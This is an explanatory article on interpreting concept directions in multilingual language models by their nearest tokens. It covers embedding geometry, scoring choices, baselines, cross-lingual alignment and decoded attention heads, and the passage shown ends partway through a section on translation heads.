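# Translations and other scripts among the nearest tokens to a concept direction in multilingual language models

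## How a concept direction gets a list of nearest tokens

A language model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space where those vectors lie. A direction carries no label. To find out what one stands for, researchers usually rank the model's whole vocabulary by how closely each entry's own vector points the same way, and then read the top of the ranking. In a multilingual model the top entries often come from several writing systems at once, and to an English reader the result can look like noise. These are the ten entries nearest to one direction in Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google:

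> 降低, ಕಡಿಮೆ, जद, lowering, 減少, cautious, reductions, пони, cautions, clarinet

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, obtained the direction by fine-tuning the model to pick the safe option in made-up scenarios, without ever labelling which option was safe. The fine-tuning turned out to add a vector along nearly the same line to the model's internal state whatever the text was, and they averaged those additions. Their glosses, which came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, make the list a good deal easier to read:

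| Token | Gloss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 降低 | Chinese: to reduce, lower | 0.08 |
| ಕಡಿಮೆ | Kannada: less, low, reduced | 0.08 |
| जद | Hindi: if, when | 0.08 |
| lowering | | 0.07 |
| 減少 | Japanese or Chinese: reduction | 0.07 |
| cautious | | 0.07 |
| reductions | | 0.07 |
| пони | Russian: lowering, reduction | 0.07 |
| cautions | | 0.07 |
| clarinet | | 0.07 |

Eight of the ten tokens now concern lowering or caution, while a reader who knows only English would have counted four. Some doubt remains because "clarinet" does not fit, "if, when" does not really fit, and пони, which alone is Russian for "pony", fits only as the beginning of a longer word such as понижение (lowering). The same method also gave no readable list when the fine-tuning task was to infer the location of an anonymised city or the rule behind an unnamed function.

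### Tokens, fragments and scripts

Each entry in such a list is a token, which is a word, word fragment or single character from the fixed vocabulary a model uses for input and output. Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023), in *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, give typical vocabulary sizes of 32,000 to 65,000 for mainly monolingual models and about 250,000 for highly multilingual ones. The usual algorithms build a vocabulary by merging character sequences that often occur together, so a common word ends up as one token and a rarer word as several pieces. Even 250,000 entries are few for a hundred languages, so a multilingual vocabulary contains many pieces. Wen-Yi and Mimno found only 40% of mT5's vocabulary entries and 48% of XLM-R's in multilingual dictionaries, though the share of real words is probably somewhat higher because dictionaries omit names and many inflected forms. Pieces like *irklich*, the end of German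 *wirklich*, therefore appear in neighbour lists beside whole words.

First pieces of words are especially common near directions that affect output, because a model writes one token at a time and must produce the first piece of a word before the rest. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) added a translation vector to a model's internal state and recorded which tokens gained the most probability. For the English word "consulate", these tokens in the model Tiny Aya included *cons*, *consul*, *Kons* and *конс*. They look like beginnings of the right word in several languages, but *cons* also begins "constant" and "conserve". Laiyk and colleagues scored any translation of several tokens by its first token alone, so their ranks have the same ambiguity.

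A token's language is harder to establish than its script, the writing system its characters belong to. Wen-Yi and Mimno give the example of *war*, which is both an English noun and a German verb form meaning "was", and the model has a single vector for both. They instead used Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a category, and gave each token the category of most of its characters, so *doesn't* counts as Latin despite its apostrophe. A program can count scripts in a neighbour list this way with little room for dispute. Counting languages takes judgement, especially when the tokens are word fragments. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, found *immedi* near a direction for instant gratification in three different models. This fragment could begin English "immediately" or Italian *immediatamente*.

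### Vectors for tokens and for running text

The embedding matrix stores a vector for each input token, with one row per vocabulary entry. Each row has *d* numbers, where *d* reaches several thousand in current models. The model looks up the rows for a text and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector at each position, and the sum after a given layer is the hidden state at that position. The layers also move information between positions, so a hidden state soon holds much more than the identity of its token.

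At the end, the model turns the last hidden state *h* into a prediction. It normalises *h* and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, whose row $u_t$ belongs to token *t*:

$$\text{logit}_t = u_t \cdot h, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s}}$$

Some models, such as GPT-2, use the same table of token vectors for input and output. Others learn a separate table for each, so a direction has two lists of nearest tokens, which may differ.

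The multiplication works on any vector with *d* entries, including vectors that aren't final hidden states. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) used it to interpret a model's weights by their highest-scoring vocabulary entries. They kept only the top entries because nobody can read through a ranking of 50,000. Researchers call the same step the logit lens when they apply it to an intermediate hidden state, so a logit-lens reading is a neighbour list for that hidden state.

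They also left out the normalisation, reasoning that it changes only a vector's length. For many models this is only roughly true, because the final normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which can change the vector's direction.

### Where the direction comes from

A concept direction is a vector in this space that someone takes to stand for one concept. The idea that models represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) find mixed evidence for it, since sentiment and truthfulness look like directions in several models while the days of the week lie on a circle. They consider a claim about a direction well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the concept and the data. The method used to find the direction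 also matters, and four methods are common.

Most often, researchers subtract one average from another. They collect texts that express the concept and texts that do not, average the hidden states over each set at one layer, and take the difference:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{concept}} - \bar h_{\text{contrast}}$$

Scherbakov and colleagues built directions this way for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty, with 1,000 synthetic stories for each side. Small samples give unstable directions. Two directions built from separate sets of 8 stories per side had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47 (1 would mean the same direction), while sets of 500 gave a similarity above 0.99. They also stress that the direction depends on both concepts in the pair, so warmth against coldness can give a different vector from warmth against some other opposite.

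There is a shorter method for single words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the hidden state just before a model's reply to the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and subtracts the mean hidden state for other words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses nearly the same method, with 100 unrelated common nouns as the baseline.

Another approach starts from the token tables and averages the differences between paired words:

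$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(u_{y_i} - u_{x_i}\right)$$

Pairs like *king* and *queen* give a direction for gender. Translation pairs like *good* and *bueno*, or *bad* and *malo*, which *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) uses as examples, give a direction for language, because subtracting one word from the other largely cancels their shared meaning. A language can therefore have a direction, just as a concept can. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) estimated 28 contrasts between languages this way. They had to drop every translation that the vocabulary splits into pieces, so their sample favours common words. Word-pair arithmetic can also seem more reliable than it is. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, an older set of word vectors, reportedly scored 75% on one set of analogy questions and under 30% on a larger one.

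Singular value decomposition can find directions without anyone choosing a concept in advance. It takes a matrix, such as a stack of difference vectors or one of the model's weight matrices, and returns perpendicular directions (singular vectors), ordered by how much of the matrix each accounts for. When Scherbakov and colleagues decomposed their 1,036 directions, the leading singular vector accounted for 23 to 25% of the total in each of three models. It had trust and collaboration at one end and exploitation at the other, and they named it valence. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so both ends of its neighbour list need reading.

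A sparse autoencoder also works without named concepts. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i, \qquad \text{with most } a_i = 0$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature, and so a candidate concept direction. Lee and colleagues mention a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and features in the small model Pythia-70M for things like words that begin with "w". A feature for words that begin with "w" concerns spelling, so its nearest tokens would presumably have no common meaning to translate.

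The method used to compute a direction can change which languages appear in the list, even for the same model and concepts. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) decodes directions for human values, such as benevolence, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. About 2% of the top 25 tokens were non-English for directions from the model's unprompted expression of a value, and 4.7% were for directions from prompts that called for the value. For the part of the prompted direction perpendicular to the unprompted one, the share was 20.2%. Interpreting a share of non-English tokens therefore requires knowing how the direction was computed.

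### Cosine and dot product

Given a direction *v* and a row $u_t$ for each token, two scores are in general use:

$$\text{dot}(t) = u_t \cdot v, \qquad \cos(t) = \frac{u_t \cdot v}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The length of *v* is the same for every token, so it cannot affect either ranking. The two lists differ only because the length, or norm, of $u_t$ varies between tokens. Suppose *v* has length 1, token A's vector has length 2 and a cosine of 0.3 with *v*, and token B's vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5. The dot products are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so A ranks above B by dot product but below it by cosine.

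Which score to use depends on the purpose. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) treats the tokens nearest to a steering vector (a vector added to hidden states to change what the model writes) as the tokens that vector promotes. The dot product is the natural choice for that purpose because, ignoring the normalisation, adding *v* to the last hidden state raises the logit of *t* by exactly $u_t \cdot v$. Cosine compares only directions, which suits a question about meaning, but it can include tokens whose rows are so short that adding *v* would barely change their logits. Subtracting the average row from every $u_t$ shifts all dot products by the same amount, so their order stays the same, but it can change the order of a list ranked by cosine.

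Marinov and colleagues use a third score, $u_t^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the unembedding rows. This score gives less weight to agreement between $u_t$ and $v$ along axes on which the rows vary widely.

The size of the scores also matters, because even the nearest token can be a weak match. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) describes trained input vectors that each stand for an instruction. The vector for answering in French had the embedding of "French" as its nearest neighbour, at a cosine of 0.44 to 0.52. Its starting point favoured this match, since training began from the average embedding of the instruction's own words. For another of these vectors, the best match reached only 0.09 to 0.10, which the paper calls effectively near-random. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026)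 compares the output vectors of software tools' names with directions that switch a model from one tool to another. The average cosine was about 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.24 in Qwen 3 4B, against 0.013 for random directions.

By these standards, the cosines of 0.07 to 0.08 in the safety list are low. In a space of *d* dimensions, the cosines between a random direction and unrelated vectors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. With 4,000 dimensions and 250,000 tokens, close to the size of Gemma 3 12B, the standard deviation is 0.016 and the highest cosine would be about 0.07 by chance. Real token vectors are not independent of each other, so this calculation is only a rough guide. But it means that the case for the safety list depends almost entirely on eight entries agreeing in meaning, and therefore on the glosses.

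### A toy example

A small illustration with invented numbers shows how the choice of baseline decides whether translations appear. Take four perpendicular axes of length 1: *c* for the concept of a flower, *e* for English, *z* for Chinese and *o* for everything else. Three tokens have these vectors, each also of length 1, so that cosine and dot product agree as long as the direction has length 1 too:

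- flower = 0.8*c* + 0.6*e*
- 花 = 0.6*c* + 0.8*z*
- table = 0.6*e* + 0.8*o*

(花 means "flower" in Japanese as well. The example simply decrees that it is Chinese.)

The scores against the pure concept direction *c* are 0.80 for "flower", 0.60 for 花 and 0 for "table". Suppose a researcher instead averages hidden states over English texts about flowers and subtracts nothing. The average contains both the concept and the Englishness of the texts, so the direction is (*c* + *e*)/√2. The score for "flower" rises to 0.99, while 花 and "table" tie at 0.42, so the translation ranks no higher than an unrelated English word. A real vocabulary has thousands of English tokens like "table", so 花 could easily drop out of the top of the list.

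Subtracting a baseline fixes this. The average over English texts on many different subjects is *e*, so subtracting it from *c* + *e* leaves *c* and restores the first ranking. Even if a fraction *k* of the English component remains, 花 scores 0.6 and "table" scores 0.6*k* before rescaling, so the translation still ranks higher for any *k* below 1.

A mismatched baseline can err in the other direction. Let half the flower texts be Chinese and keep the baseline all English. The difference is then *c* − 0.5*e* + 0.5*z*, and 花 overtakes "flower" by a wide margin although no token vector has changed:

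| Direction, rescaled to length 1 | flower | 花 | table |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| *c* + *e* (English texts, no baseline) | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| *c* + *e* − *e* (English texts, English baseline) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| *c* − 0.5*e* + 0.5*z* (mixed texts, English baseline) | 0.41 | 0.82 | −0.24 |

Most of the toy model has counterparts in real models. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) starts from the observation that hidden states share a common offset, which any plain average picks up. Subtracting this offset improved steering, though not at every layer of GPT-J. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, subtract the mean over neutral English prompts from the mean over a model's fine-tuning data. They also extracted a direction for coherent English, similar to the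 axis *e*, that completely separated English answers from French ones in Qwen3-14B. Their direction isolates language less cleanly than *e* does, because the examples used to extract it also contrasted formats and personas.

Language differences rarely cancel completely. Scherbakov and colleagues used the same five languages on both sides of every pair, which should have removed the effect of language. But the contrast from the Mandarin stories differed from the contrast from the other four languages by an offset 9 to 12% as long as the concept direction. Part of that offset recurred across concepts, which suggests that it relates more to Mandarin than to any one concept.

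In the first row of the table, an English word comes first even though the direction *c* contains no English, because "flower" has a stronger *c* component than 花. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) proposes a similar account of real models, in which tokens and hidden states lie on a sphere and English tokens have the stronger concept component because English dominated the training text.

### What the evidence has to settle

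A neighbour list in several scripts therefore leaves three questions open, and they call for different evidence.

1. Is the list about one concept? This turns on the glosses, on how many entries fit them, and on whether a random direction would have done as well.
2. Is the concept shared across languages? "Flower" and 花 may both lie near *c* in the output table while the model uses some other direction when it processes Chinese text.
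3. Does the model compute in English? English tokens at the top of a list are what one would expect if it does. They are also what one would expect from a language-neutral concept that happens to lie closer to its English tokens.

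## Evidence from the geometry of token embeddings

The embedding matrix is the simplest place to look for concepts that several languages share. A token's row is the same in every text, so its nearest rows don't depend on the choice of prompt, layer or baseline. If the row for Chinese 拥有 ("own") lies close to the rows for Thai and Turkish words meaning "have" and "own", training produced that closeness.

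### Translations among the neighbours in mT5

Wen-Yi and Mimno compared the input embedding tables of two model families, XLM-R and mT5. Both were trained to fill gaps in text from about a hundred languages, without translated sentence pairs. XLM-R has only an encoder, which processes text, while mT5 also has a decoder, which generates it. They picked these two from six candidates because both have large vocabularies, which also overlap most outside the Latin script, at 59.4%. BLOOM's vocabulary is as large but doesn't cover Slavic languages, Japanese or Korean. At the XL size, XLM-R has 3.5 billion parameters and mT5 has 3.7 billion, so scale is unlikely to explain a difference between them.

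They again used Unicode categories, which cover numbers, punctuation and symbols as well as scripts, to measure how mixed a token's neighbours are. For a random 1% of tokens, they counted how many categories appeared among each token's 50 nearest neighbours. The average was 7.61 in mT5-XL and 1.64 in XLM-R-XL.

This count measures translation only indirectly. It misses translations within one script. The twelve published neighbours of "Comment" in mT5-XL include *Kommentar*, *Commentaire* and *comentário*, yet they span only two categories, Latin and Cyrillic. The count can also be high when the neighbours are not translations, because 50 tokens drawn at random would come from many scripts. The average therefore shows that mT5 mixes scripts, but only the lists of neighbours can show whether the tokens it groups together are related in meaning.

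The lists are also less stable in mT5 than in XLM-R. Wen-Yi and Mimno took 45,000 tokens shared by mT5, XLM-R and BLOOM and compared each token's 100 nearest neighbours across models. On average, two sizes of XLM-R had up to 60 of the 100 neighbours in common, while two sizes of mT5 had only 20 to 30. The list for the same word would therefore be mostly different in another mT5 model, although the new entries might be translations too.

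### How one table can hold both script and meaning

An embedding table that groups translations together can still encode script. For each script category, Wen-Yi and Mimno trained a linear classifier, which draws one flat boundary through the space, on a balanced set where guessing would score 50%. The classifiers' average accuracy was 93.32% in mT5-XL and 99.24% in XLM-R-XL. The error rate was nearly nine times as high in mT5-XL, but accuracy there was still far above chance.

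A little geometry shows why there is no conflict. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a concept part of length *C* and a script part of length *S*, and that different parts are all perpendicular to each other. Then two cosines decide what the neighbour lists look like:

$$\cos(\text{translations in two scripts}) = \frac{C^2}{C^2+S^2}, \qquad \cos(\text{unrelated words in one script}) = \frac{S^2}{C^2+S^2}$$

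With *C* = 1 and *S* = 0.3, these are 0.92 and 0.08, and translations rank first. With *S* = 1.5, they are 0.31 and 0.69, and unrelated words in the same script rank first because *S* is now larger than *C*.

A classifier can separate two scripts whichever part is longer, as long as the gap between the scripts along some direction is wide compared with the spread of the tokens. In 2,000 dimensions, concept parts of length 1 that point in random directions spread by only about 0.02 along any single direction, while script parts of length 0.3 put two scripts 0.42 apart. The classifier would therefore succeed easily at either value of *S*. Real embedding tables are less regular, but this explanation fits both models if the script part is long in XLM-R and short in mT5.

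Older work on sentences found much the same structure. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) studied an encoder that Google had trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They averaged the hidden states of each sentence into one vector and computed the mean difference between the vectors of 5,000 English sentences and those of their German translations. In all but the bottom layers, adding this difference to an English sentence's vector made the correct German sentence its nearest neighbour over half the time. English and German sentences were thus separated by nearly the same offset each time. The exception matters for token embeddings because the bottom layers are closest to the embedding table.

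### What the published lists contain

Wen-Yi and Mimno published neighbour lists for five tokens. Three of the mT5-XL lists, sorted by how each entry relates to the original token, look like this:

| Token | Translations | Same name by sound | Related words | Fragments and entries without a gloss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *miliki* (Malay, "possess") | 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Nike | 0 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| アメリカ (Japanese, "America") | 4 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

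The list for *miliki* is the best evidence of shared meaning. Its translations include Chinese 拥有 and 具备, Spanish *tiene*, Turkish *sahip* ("owner"), Khmer មាន and Thai มี, none of which resembles *miliki* in spelling or sound. The four related words are all Malay. Two are about possession, and the other two mean "do" and "give". The last group is harder to judge. The German fragment *irklich*, from the word for "really", is unrelated to owning. *Possu* could be the start of Portuguese *possuir* ("to possess"), but it is also a Finnish word for a pig.

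"Nike" is a name, so it has no translation. Its neighbours include the name in Japanese (ナイキ), Korean (나이키) and Arabic script, six sportswear names such as Adidas and Reebok, the word "sneaker", and *SICS*, the end of "ASICS". The three transliterations are the closest matches in meaning, but someone who reads only English could not read them.

For アメリカ, meaning and sound are hard to separate. Nine entries are forms of the same name, such as *Amerika*, Америка and the German adjective *amerikanische*. Four others, 미국, 米国, 美国 and 美國, mean "USA" but sound quite different from アメリカ. The related words are the Japanese for "American", "England" and "France", and the fragment is *meerika*.

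The corresponding XLM-R-XL lists are mostly in one script, but they still contain related words. The tokens nearest to "Nike" include Adidas, Puma, Sony, BMW and Ferrari, along with *Mike*, which differs by one letter. Those nearest to *miliki* include Malay and Swahili words, probably because *miliki* is also a Swahili verb for owning and the embedding table has only one row for both languages. Wen-Yi and Mimno recorded only one language for each entry, which can mislead. For example, they glossed *bawa* as Swahili for "wing", but it is also Malay for "bring", which fits better among the other verbs.

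In XLM-R-XL, the 20 neighbours of アメリカ also include five names for America or the USA in Korean, Chinese and Persian. That list spans four scripts, well above the model's average of 1.64, and the mT5 list for the same token is also above its model's average. The averages are therefore a better guide to a typical list than these examples.

Japanese writes borrowed words mostly in Katakana, and many native words and grammatical endings in Hiragana. In mT5-XL, Katakana tokens have neighbours in more scripts, most often Latin, while Hiragana tokens mainly have neighbours in Hiragana and Chinese characters. This is probably because borrowed words and foreign names have close counterparts in many languages, whereas a Hiragana token is often a particle or an ending with no one-word equivalent elsewhere. Wen-Yi and Mimno also sampled tokens from ten frequency bands and found no correlation between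 a token's frequency and the number of categories among its neighbours.

They also say they cannot explain why the two families differ. XLM-R and mT5 have different architectures, training methods and training texts, and separating these causes would require training new models. One possible cause is that XLM-R uses the same embedding table for input and output, while mT5 uses separate tables. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found that a shared table comes to resemble an output table more than an input table. They aligned the shared table of one version of OLMo-1B with each of the two separate tables of another version. The mean cosine similarity between matching tokens was 0.719 for the output table and 0.525 for the input table.

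A language model uses its output table to distinguish between possible next tokens, and the next word after a Malay sentence is rarely Turkish. Training could therefore push translations apart when input and output share a table, but let them group together in mT5's separate input table. This is only a guess, since Lopardo and colleagues studied OLMo, GPT-Neo, Pythia and Qwen3, not mT5.

### Tokens that match by sound

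Some fragments have no meaning to translate, yet still have a counterpart in another script. Sannigrahi and Bawden (2023), in *Investigating Lexical Sharing in Multilingual Machine Translation for Indian Languages*, trained small models to translate Hindi, Nepali and Gujarati into English. Hindi and Nepali use the Devanagari script, and Gujarati has its own, so a syllable such as *pa* is a different token in each script. They then measured the cosine between tokens for the same syllable:

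| Syllable | Cosine between the Gujarati and Devanagari tokens |
|---|---|
| *ma* | 0.75 |
| *pa* | 0.73 |
| *ka* | 0.66 |
| *fa* | 0.45 |
| *da* | 0.35 |

The average cosine with all other tokens was 0.01 to 0.04. Each Gujarati syllable was also closer to its Devanagari counterpart than to the other four Devanagari syllables, although the margin was small for *da*, which had a cosine of 0.35 with Devanagari *da* and 0.26 with Devanagari *ka*.

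The model had no audio of these syllables, so it must have matched them through the contexts they appear in. Hindi and Gujarati share many words, often from Sanskrit, that have the same sound and meaning. If *pa* begins such a word in both scripts, the two tokens appear in similar contexts and lead to the same English translation. Training on translation rewards the model for treating them alike more directly than ordinary pre-training does.

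The model also used this match when translating. When Sannigrahi and Bawden rewrote half the words of Gujarati test sentences in Devanagari, translation quality fell by only 0.2 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. It fell by 0.7 points for Hindi sentences with half their words in Gujarati script. This is good evidence that the embeddings of two scripts can align even if the scripts share no characters, but it comes from closely related languages and five syllables. A fragment in a neighbour list may therefore belong there even if it has no translation, and sounding it out may show why.

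### Why a missing translation proves little

A translation may be absent from a neighbour list simply because the word has no token of its own. Its embedding may also have a large script-specific component that places it some distance away, as the geometry above suggests for XLM-R. In that case, the two languages could still arrange their concepts in the same way, but in different regions of the space.

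Lopardo and colleagues trace work on this possibility to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues showed that sets of word vectors trained separately for two languages have similar shapes, so a linear map can carry one set onto the other. Others then improved the results by restricting the map to rotations. Early methods fitted the map with a bilingual dictionary. By 2018 some methods worked without one, though they usually failed on distant pairs such as English and Japanese. Because of this history, Wen-Yi and Mimno were surprised that training mT5 on unpaired text had produced a shared space for many languages as a by-product.

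The standard way to find the rotation is Procrustes analysis. Let the columns of *X* be the vectors of *n* concepts in, say, French, and the columns of *Y* the vectors of the same concepts in English. The best map is

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \lVert WX - Y \rVert_F = UV^\top, \qquad \text{where } U\Sigma V^\top = YX^\top \text{ is a singular value decomposition.}$$

The condition $W^\top W = I$ restricts the map to rotations and reflections, which preserve every distance and angle among the French vectors. In the earlier toy example, rotating the Chinese axis onto the English one raises the cosine between "flower" and 花 from 0.48 to 0.96.

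Peng and Søgaard (2024), in *Concept Space Alignment in Multilingual LLMs*, applied the method to ten language models. They took 4,397 noun concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, each with a word in English, French, Romanian, Basque, Finnish, Japanese and Thai. They fitted each map on 3,000 concepts and tested it on the other 1,397. Their vectors were hidden states, either for the word alone or for a prompt to summarise the concept in one word, so the results concern the model's processing and not its embedding table. They ranked English matches by a version of cosine similarity that discounts hubs, which are vectors close to almost everything. The score is precision at 1, the percentage of test concepts whose top-ranked match is correct.

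| Model | Vector from | Language | Before the map | After the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-7B1 | prompt | French | 2.58 | 55.62 |
| mT0-xxl | prompt | Finnish | 5.15 | 34.93 |
| mT0-xxl | prompt | Japanese | 6.73 | 33.36 |
| Llama2-13B | prompt | French | 59.27 | 53.61 |
| Llama2-13B | word alone | Japanese | 24.19 | 6.37 |
| BLOOMZ-7B1 | prompt | Thai | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The first row is the clearest example. In BLOOMZ-7B1, a rotation fitted on other concepts recovered over half the French-English pairs. Without the rotation, a search for the English neighbours of French concepts found the right one less than 3% of the time, which could suggest that the model keeps the languages apart. Identical spelling can't account for the recovered pairs, since only about 15% of the French words look the same as the English ones.

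The lower rows show that the map can also reduce precision. A rotation in thousands of dimensions has millions of free parameters, and 3,000 pairs may be too few to fit it well. For Llama2-13B's Japanese word vectors, precision after mapping rose from 1.65 with 1,000 training pairs to 6.37 with 3,000, but it was 24.19 without a map. A failed map, like a missing neighbour, is therefore weak evidence against a shared arrangement.

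Peng and Søgaard also report a "ceiling", obtained by fitting the map on the test pairs as well. It reaches 98.50 for French in Llama2-13B, which they take as a sign that the languages have nearly the same structure. But that model's vectors have 5,120 dimensions, more than the number of concepts, so a rotation can match up even random vectors paired at random. The held-out figures are therefore more reliable. For Thai in the same model, the ceiling is 90.19, while precision on held-out concepts is 0.36.

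Frequent words align better. In BLOOMZ-7B1, the French score after mapping was 64.92 for abstract concepts and 52.51 for physical ones. Peng and Søgaard attribute the gap to abstract nouns being more common in text.

### How far this carries over to current models

Most current language models are decoders, which learn by predicting the next token, and their input embedding tables can be quite different from mT5's. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) examined the tables of six decoders, including Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. For 20 English words, on average almost half of the five nearest tokens were the same word with different capitals, spacing or punctuation. The share was about two thirds for the ten words whose results were least distorted by how tokenizers split them. In DeepSeek-V3, the five nearest tokens to "run" were all variants like "Run" and ".run",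 and did not include "running".

That leaves little room for translations in a short list, but they could still appear further down. Shravan tested only English words and looked only at the five nearest neighbours, so translations might have appeared in sixth or twentieth place. Because of the variants, the first 50 neighbours in these models may cover far fewer than 50 words, so Wen-Yi and Mimno's count would need adjusting before anyone could compare the numbers.

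Decoder models seem to keep languages separate. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) finds that the late-layer features that determine the output language can be predicted linearly from early-layer features and token embeddings. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) finds that Spanish, Portuguese and French sentences form separate clusters in the middle and final layers of Llama 3.2 1B, with less overlap in the final layers.

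Tokens that mean the same in two languages also tend to have more similar vectors, at least in the middle layers, and some experimental evidence suggests that sharing vocabulary strengthens this effect. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small decoders on English and one other language while controlling which tokens the two languages had in common. At layer 6, they measured the similarity between each token's English and foreign vectors. Similarity was higher for tokens that mean the same in both languages, such as "actor", than for tokens that do not. The difference was at least 1.3 standard deviations when the languages shared their full overlapping vocabulary, and between 0.5 and 1.0 when they had no tokens in common.

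Shared tokens thus seem to help align two languages, but they can also align words with different meanings. When English and Chinese shared only tokens with different meanings, those tokens ended up more similar across the languages than tokens with the same meaning. The same happened with Turkish, Arabic and Swahili, but not with Spanish or German. This effect may explain a false friend in a neighbour list.

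None of this evidence shows that translations are close neighbours in the embedding tables of current decoders, as they are in mT5's. This is easy to check for any open-weight model, since it requires only the table. But if a model has separate input and output tables, a result for the input table may not hold for the output table. Lopardo and colleagues found a mean cosine of only 0.574 between the two tables of one OLMo model, even after fitting the best linear map between them.

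Tokens can also be among the nearest to a concept direction without being near each other. In the safety list from Gemma 3 12B, 降低 and ಕಡಿಮೆ each had a cosine of 0.08 with the direction. Their shared component along that direction adds only 0.08 × 0.08, or 0.0064, to the cosine between the two tokens, and the rest of their vectors could be perpendicular. So the list for a concept direction could be full of translations even if no token in the embedding table had a translation nearby.

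## Evidence from token lists decoded from weights, attention heads and steering vectors

To decode a direction into a token list, researchers follow the procedure that Dar and colleagues used on model weights. It has three steps:

1. Take a vector *v* with *d* entries. It may come from a weight matrix, or it may be the average of what one part of the model adds to the hidden state.
2. Multiply it by the unembedding matrix. The result, $W_U v$, has one score for each vocabulary entry, and the score for token *t* is $u_t \cdot v$.
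3. Sort the scores and read ten or twenty tokens at each end. Adding *v* to the last hidden state favours the tokens at the top and disfavours those at the bottom.

### Why both ends matter, and what early layers hide

Reading both ends is essential for singular vectors. An attention head, for example, is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier positions to the current one. Normalisation aside, it multiplies each earlier hidden state *x* by a matrix $W_{OV}$ and adds the results to the current hidden state, weighted by how much attention each position gets. Singular value decomposition turns that multiplication into a sum:

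$$W_{OV}\,x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(p_i \cdot x)\,q_i$$

Each term adds an output direction $q_i$ in proportion to how far *x* points along an input direction $p_i$, so $q_i$ is the vector to decode. Reversing the signs of both $p_i$ and $q_i$ leaves the term unchanged, and software may return either version. When $p_i \cdot x$ is negative, the head subtracts a multiple of $q_i$, which favours the tokens at the bottom of the list, so both ends of the list describe something the head does. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) applies the same decomposition to the MLP sublayers of GPT-2 models, treating $p_i$ as a detector of input patterns and $q_i$ as its effect.

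Decoding is less informative for early layers. A vector added at layer 5 changes the output directly, by $u_t \cdot v$, and indirectly, through its effect on every later layer. $W_U v$ covers only the direct part. If the vector mainly acts by triggering something in layer 20, its token list may look like noise even though it has a large effect on the output. The direct part also shrinks if later layers increase the norm of the hidden state, because the final normalisation rescales the whole sum.

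### Heads for text that isn't English

In an early multilingual example, *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) measured how much each attention head in Llama 2-7B contributed to processing general web text, code, arithmetic, and sentences in English, Russian, Italian and Spanish. Some heads that contributed little on general text were important for Russian, Italian and Spanish. Ferrando and Voita decoded the singular vectors of these heads and concluded that the heads promote tokens in many languages but not in English.

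A head in layer 23 fits this description well. One of its lists contains single characters and fragments in Cyrillic, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic script, such as ры, 会 and と. Another contains French and Italian pieces such as *tout*, *pour* and *immagini*. The tokens in these lists aren't translations of each other, and the main thing they have in common is that they aren't English. A head in layer 13 fits less well, because one of its lists includes *Sydney*, *Queensland*, *Australian* and *bush*.

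The same set of lists contains a real translation, but it is in the list for an attention head for code. That list's ten tokens are nine forms of "return" and the character 返, which means "return" in Chinese and Japanese.

Ferrando and Voita found no heads specific to Russian, Italian or Spanish. They suggest that Llama 2's training text contained too little of each language for dedicated heads to develop.

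### Translation heads in Gemma 3

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) separated attention heads that select the output language from those that preserve a sentence's meaning. They studied Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama models translating ten languages to and from English.

Their prompts contained five sentences with translations, followed by a new sentence to translate. There was no instruction, and no language was named. They then spoiled the examples in two different ways:

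- They replaced the translations with correct translations into assorted other languages, which kept the meaning but removed the clue to the target language.
- They replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the target language, which kept the language but removed the link in meaning.

For each head, they inserted its average output from intact prompts into a run on a spoiled prompt (a form of activation patching) and measured how much this raised the log probability of the correct next token. They call the heads that helped most on prompts with mixed languages *language heads*, and those that helped most on prompts with unrelated sentences *translation heads*.

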